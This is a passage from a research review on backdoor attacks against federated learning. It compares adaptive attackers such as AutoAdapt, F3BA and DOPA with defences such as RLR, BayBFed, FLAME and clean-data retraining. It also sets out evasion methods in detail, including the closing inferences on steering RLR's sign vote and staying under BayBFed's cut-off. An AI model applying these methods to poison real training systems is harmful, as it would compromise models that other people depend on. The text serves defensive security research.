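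The dataset also mattered. With a trigger size of 5 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, attack success was 95.0% with FedAvg, 93.0% with FLTrust and 96.7% with RepGuard, so the two defences gave little or no protection. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, the rate was 99.9% with FedAvg but between 40.0% and 58.6% with FLTrust and three versions of RepGuard.

The 99.9% attack success rate may overstate the effect of the backdoor. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, 96% of connections are harmless, and the attackers' target class was also "harmless". The FedAvg model's accuracy averaged over the ten classes was only 15.2%, not far above the 10% that a model would get by calling everything harmless. Such a model would have an attack success rate of 100% without any backdoor. The defended models averaged higher, though still only 23% to 28%, so some of their apparent protection may come from recognising attacks better in general.

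Tusar and Sazid used six random seeds for each setting. In a pilot with three seeds, one version of RepGuard seemed significantly better than FLTrust at stopping the backdoor on this dataset, but the difference was not significant with six. Their study covered one small network and one kind of trigger, and did not include RLR or BayBFed.

### Designing a trigger test

Lian and colleagues end with a checklist for attacks that involve several clients. Combined with the results on colour and strength, it suggests the following design:

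| Part of the test | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Whole and split trigger, with the same malicious clients | Malicious clients and updates per round, amount of poisoned data, any scaling |
| Layout | Pieces close together and far apart | Positions, and success of each piece and combination |
| Appearance | Several sizes or strengths, and at least two colours for images | Success of the same trigger on an unattacked model |
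| Local training | Number of passes, tuned separately for each attack | Settings tried and chosen |
| Duration | Rounds with and without malicious updates | Attack success and main-task accuracy at the same points |
| Defence | Rule and its settings, without knowledge of the trigger | Share of malicious updates admitted, where the rule filters clients |
| Repetition | Random seeds | Result for each seed as well as the average |

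Seed-by-seed results are especially important for split triggers, which often either work well or fail. On MNIST with the small convolutional network and two training passes, the split trigger had an average success rate of 36.0% and a standard deviation of 49.2 points. A reader who saw only the average would expect a moderately effective backdoor, but hardly any of the runs produced one.

Researchers can test the pieces of a trigger without any new training, by adding each of the 15 combinations of four pieces to the test pictures and running them through a finished model. For the RLR experiment on CIFAR-10, this would mean marking the dog pictures with each line of the plus sign separately. Changing the layout, size or colour, however, requires new training runs. Testing two layouts, three sizes and two colours, each with a whole and a split trigger and five seeds, takes 120 runs for a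 single defence.

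## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the tests described so far used a ready-made attack, so they show whether a defence stops an attacker who knows nothing about it. But researchers publish their defences, so an attacker can run the same rule on their own computer and revise the attack until the malicious update passes. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue, as cryptographers do, that a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker anyone can define, because a defence that stops that attacker will also stop weaker ones. A defence that fails this test may still stop a less well-informed attacker.

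### What "adaptive" means

Definitions of what an adaptive attacker can do vary between papers. The most common one comes from the constrain-and-scale attack, whose training loss uses a fixed weight α to balance the backdoor objective against one evasion term. BayBFed used this definition in its own adaptive test.

Krauß and Dmitrienko point out that this works badly against a server that checks several quantities. Suppose the loss for the main task and the backdoor is 10, and two evasion terms have values of 1 and 0.0001. Training will hardly reduce the smaller term, although it may measure exactly what gives the client away. Their "strong adaptive adversary" therefore minimises

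$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,(\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_2 + \cdots)$$

where the factors $\lambda$ bring every evasion term up to the size of the largest loss. In the example they would be 10 and 100,000. This attacker can also overwrite chosen parameters with those of an honestly trained model. It got past all nine earlier defences that Krauß and Dmitrienko tested.

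In *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (NDSS security symposium, 2024), Krauß, König and colleagues argue that the fixed weight α is a weakness in the attack. An attacker has to try many values and may find none that works. The evasion term also keeps changing the model after the update already looks normal, which weakens the backdoor for no benefit.

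AutoAdapt first trains honest models to find the normal range of each quantity. If honest models lie at distances of 0.8 to 1.1 from the shared model and the malicious one lies at 1.5, AutoAdapt penalises the distance until it falls to 1.1. It then removes the penalty and restores it only if the malicious model leaves the range again.

AutoAdapt and the fixed-weight method were compared on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. Both could disguise the model as a whole, or its last layer alone. When the attacker had to match honest models in every layer, AutoAdapt satisfied 28 limits at once almost perfectly, while the fixed-weight method left at least one layer outside the normal range. A filter that compared models layer by layer would therefore look secure under the older definition of an adaptive attacker but not under the newer one.

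AutoAdapt also got past a simple clustering filter, FoolsGold, Krum and Multi-Krum. The Krum result is weak evidence, because Krum's guarantee covers at most eight malicious clients among 20. Krauß and colleagues also report that AutoAdapt is up to 15 times faster than the older method, but they compare it with nine complete runs of that method, one for each value of α. Compared with a single run, AutoAdapt was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast.

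Fenaux and colleagues assume the strongest attacker, who knows the server's rule and settings and sees every honest update in the current round before sending the malicious ones.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How the attacker hides |
|---|---|---|
| One evasion term | One quantity that the server checks | Fixed trade-off, chosen by hand |
| Strong adaptive | Several quantities | Evasion terms scaled to equal size, then a fixed trade-off |
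| AutoAdapt | Several quantities and their normal ranges | Trade-off adjusts until every quantity is in range |
| Full information | The rule, its settings and all honest updates | Simulates the server's decision before sending |

### F3BA, an early broad test

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested seven defences with an attack called F3BA. The malicious client alters the parameters that matter least for the main task, usually about 1% of the total, so that they respond strongly to the trigger. It then adjusts the trigger to fit them and trains the model as usual, but doesn't scale the update. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, the server chose participants at random, and the clients' data were moderately unequal (α = 1.0 in the Dirichlet split).

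RLR failed against F3BA. Fang and Chen plot the attack's success rates without printing the numbers, but they describe RLR as easy to break and give evidence of why. They tracked the share of parameters on which the sign vote fell short of the threshold. Under DBA, the split-trigger attack, this share was much higher than in ordinary FedAvg training, but under F3BA it was about the same. F3BA changed too few parameters to affect the vote much, so RLR had little to reverse.

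| Defence | What the server does | Accuracy without attack, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack, Tiny-ImageNet | Result against F3BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Averages updates | 71.7% | 37.8% | Failed |
| RLR | Reverses disputed steps | 65.6% | 33.2% | Failed |
| Bulyan | Selects central updates, then averages values near the median | 61.0% | 28.9% | Failed against an adapted version |
| DeepSight | Inspects and clusters models | 64.3% | 31.1% | Failed |
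| FedDF | Trains the shared model to imitate the clients' combined predictions | 70.0% | 37.0% | Failed |
| FedRAD | As FedDF, but uses median predictions | 68.6% | 35.9% | Failed |
| FedMV | Prunes parts of the network that clients rank as inactive | 63.3% | 32.1% | Failed |
| CRFL | Clips the model and adds noise | Not listed | Not listed | Failed with little noise |

The standard version of F3BA failed against the Bulyan defence, so a test with that version alone would have counted as a success for Bulyan. Fang and Chen then switched to a version that alters less conspicuous parameters. With four malicious clients out of 20, the most that Bulyan can allow for, the attack succeeded 61.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92.5% on Tiny-ImageNet after 100 rounds. With two, it succeeded about 10% of the time on both.

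CRFL comes with a proof that small enough triggers cannot change a prediction. With enough noise, it stopped F3BA in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy.

Fitting the trigger contributed more to F3BA's success than altering the parameters did. Against CRFL on CIFAR-10, ordinary poisoning had a success rate of 84.5% after 100 rounds. Altering the parameters raised it to 85.6%, and fitting the trigger raised it to 98.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the corresponding rates after 50 rounds were 50.8%, 71.4% and 98.8%.

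### A single client that doesn't know the defence

Later attacks need fewer malicious clients. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one among 100. The server sampled ten clients per round for the 50 rounds of the attack, so the malicious client took part about five times. The attack used no information about the server's rule, so it was not adaptive in any of the senses above. Instead, it simulated several ways in which honest clients might train the model and tuned the trigger to work on all of them.

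Qin and colleagues tested 13 aggregation rules, including plain FedAvg but not RLR or BayBFed. The table gives attack success rates for seven of these rules, using ResNet-18 and one malicious client. The comparison attack is A3FL, which tunes its trigger to the changing model.

| Server's rule | A3FL, CIFAR-10 | DOPA, CIFAR-10 | DOPA, CIFAR-10, very unequal data | DOPA, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
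| FedAvg | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 78.0% |
| Median | 13.4% | 99.9% | 76.3% | 20.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 23.2% | 100% | 100% | 54.1% |
| FoolsGold | 88.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| FLAME | 8.1% | 99.1% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Krum | 11.2% | 42.8% | 46.9% | 0.9% |
| FLTrust | 25.3% | 46.0% | 37.9% | 99.0% |

On CIFAR-10, A3FL had a success rate of 8.1% against FLAME, while another attack with the same resources reached 99.1%. Testing with A3FL alone would have missed this weakness. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, FLAME and Krum both stopped DOPA.

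Part of DOPA's success on CIFAR-10 comes from the trigger alone, without a backdoor. Qin and colleagues applied one of its triggers to a model trained without any malicious client, and the model gave the attacker's label 50.4% of the time. In some of their runs with Krum, the server never selected the malicious update, yet the trigger still worked 40% to 50% of the time. A defence can therefore block every malicious update and still leave the model vulnerable to the trigger, so the CIFAR-10 rates for Krum and FLTrust are no evidence that either rule let the backdoor in.

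All the attacks used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much DOPA's success depends on which rounds the malicious client takes part in.

### An attacker who sees the honest updates

Fenaux and colleagues base their attacks on the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters and robust averages work best when this distance is large, because filters can then detect the malicious updates and robust averages can limit their effect. Methods that repair the model after aggregation work best when the distance is small, because a weakly planted backdoor is easier to remove. An attacker who knows which kind of defence the server uses can choose a distance at which that defence fails.

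On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one malicious client was enough to break Krum or norm clipping. Two were enough to break FLAME or median-of-means, which averages clients in random groups and takes the median of the groups. It took four to break Multi-Metrics, a filter that compares models by three measures of distance. With unequal data, it took four to break FLAME and only two to break Multi-Metrics, so the ranking of the defences depends on the data even when the definition of the attacker stays the same.

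Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences but ran only seven of them. They expect the other six attacks to work, because the six untested defences rely on the same principles as the ones they broke. One of the six is AlignIns, a filter that checks whether the signs of a client's largest changes match the majority's. Running that attack would have been especially informative here, because AlignIns is the closest of the 13 defences to RLR's sign vote.

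### How defenders have replied

#### Checking more quantities

Krauß and Dmitrienko's own defence, MESAS, applies six measures to each model in sequence. They chose measures that affect one another, so that making a model look normal on one should make it look unusual on another. They report that, in tests with nine kinds of backdoor and three datasets, MESAS consistently detected even their strong adaptive attacker and added 24.37 seconds on average.

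That attacker scales the evasion terms once and then keeps α fixed, so it is weaker than AutoAdapt, which Krauß and Dmitrienko later developed with two other researchers. AutoAdapt's 28 limits covered only two measures, applied to seven layers, and those tests did not include MESAS. Fenaux and colleagues predict that their own attacker would defeat MESAS much as it defeated Multi-Metrics, but they could not test this because the code for MESAS was not public. Multi-Metrics did withstand more malicious clients than the other single defences on IID data. Extra measures can therefore make an attack harder, but there is little evidence that any fixed number of them makes it impossible.

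#### Adjusting the sensitivity every round

A filter with fixed settings gives the attacker a stationary target. In FAROS, Hu and colleagues let the server change its sensitivity according to how widely the clients' updates differ in direction. It raises every normalised entry of an update to the power

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-kD_t}$$

where $D_t$ is the spread of the updates in that round, and $\varphi_{\max}$ and $k$ are settings. Suppose two entries are 0.9 and 0.3, so one is three times the other. If the updates are nearly alike and $\varphi_t = 3$, the ratio becomes 27, which makes small differences between clients easier to see. If the updates differ widely, $\varphi_t$ stays near 1 and the server exaggerates less, to avoid removing honest clients with unusual data.

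Hu and colleagues report lower attack success and higher accuracy than with existing defences. But the attacker in their threat model has one evasion term and only partial knowledge of the system, so the tests provide little evidence about attackers who exploit the adjustment itself. Malicious clients contribute to the spread that sets the sensitivity, so in principle some of them could send scattered updates to make the server less sensitive to the others. This is an inference from the formula, not a reported result.

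#### Repairing the model after aggregation

A server that repairs the shared model doesn't need to identify malicious clients, so it could in principle use secure aggregation. But repair alone has often failed. F3BA defeated FedDF, FedRAD and FedMV. One malicious client was enough to defeat a method by Fenaux and colleagues, which briefly retrains the shared model on clean data while limiting the size of each training step.

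They then combined this retraining with each of the other defences. The table shows how many malicious clients out of 20 it took to break each defence on CIFAR-10, with the attack success rate in brackets. They appear to count a defence as broken when the rate exceeds 50%. The table gives ">8" where eight malicious clients, the most they tried, did not break the defence.

| Defence | Alone | With retraining | Accuracy with retraining |
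|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 (90.5%) | 4 (67.9%) | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (84.7%) | 79.1% |
| Krum | 1 (97.3%) | >8 (26.9%) | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 (55.6%) | >8 (13.7%) | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 (98.9%) | >8 (35.5%) | 79.6% |

The three successful combinations also worked on unequal CIFAR-10 data and on MNIST. Combining with FLAME improved the defence, but accuracy was about five percentage points lower than with FLAME alone under the same attack.

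Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations "undefeated", but that label depends on the 50% cut-off. When they tested the same three combinations with ready-made attacks, most success rates were between 3% and 4%. A rate of 35.5% is well above that and suggests that some of the backdoor survived.

The test also leaves out an attacker who adapts to the combination of filter and retraining. Fenaux and colleagues reused their attacks on the individual filters, reasoning that the best attack on a filter must also be the best once retraining is added. This follows only if a backdoor's survival depends only on the size of the deviation. However, two updates of equal size can differ in how well they withstand retraining, as Neurotoxin and edge-case backdoors show for ordinary honest training. An attacker who prepared for the retraining could therefore do better.

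Retraining also requires the server to have clean data. In the main tests, the server had 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data. A dataset this small is unlikely to contain the rare inputs that edge-case backdoors rely on.

### What an adaptive attacker could do to RLR and BayBFed

Of the attacks in this section with reported results for each defence, only F3BA was tested against RLR. AutoAdapt, DOPA and the full-information attacks were not tested against either RLR or BayBFed. Apart from the F3BA result, what follows is inferred from how the two defences work.

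Adaptive attackers can get past filters by making malicious updates look ordinary, but under RLR this doesn't give them more votes, so they still need enough honest clients to agree. However, the vote constrains only the direction of a change, so once enough clients agree on a direction, attackers can still contribute most of the change's size.

Attackers could do this much more easily if they knew the honest votes. Suppose two of ten clients are malicious, θ = 4, and the eight honest clients vote at random on a parameter. There is a 36% chance that at least five honest clients vote the attackers' way, which is enough for the step to pass. There is a 27% chance that they split four to four. The server will then reverse the average, so attackers who want an increase can push for a decrease. An attacker who saw the votes in advance could therefore steer about 64% of such parameters. Ozdayi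 and colleagues found that reversed malicious training failed against RLR, but their attackers did not know which parameters the server would reverse.

Leaving disputed parameters unchanged, as the AND-mask does, would rule out the second possibility, and trimming or clipping would limit the size of the changes that pass. None of these measures would stop small changes that honest clients' updates happen to support.

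A statistical filter has a different weakness, because it constrains only the statistics it computes. According to its printed formulas, BayBFed's score depends mainly on the cosine similarity between a client's model and the shared one. BayBFed also uses the distance between the two models. On CIFAR-10, AutoAdapt brought both measures into the range of honest clients, so an attacker using the same method could probably disguise both from BayBFed.

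A malicious model that looks honest could still be rejected. BayBFed removes clients with above-average scores, so if honest scores were spread evenly around the average, a perfect imitation would pass only about half the time. AutoAdapt's models also tended to sit at the edge of the normal range, which could give them above-average scores. However, an attacker who takes part repeatedly might need to succeed only occasionally, and one with full information could calculate the cut-off and stay below it.

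Retraining on clean data might help both families, since it doesn't depend on votes or scores. The results with Krum and median-of-means suggest that how much it helps would depend on how large a malicious change gets through first. RLR doesn't limit that size unless the operator adds clipping, so retraining might do little for RLR without clipping.
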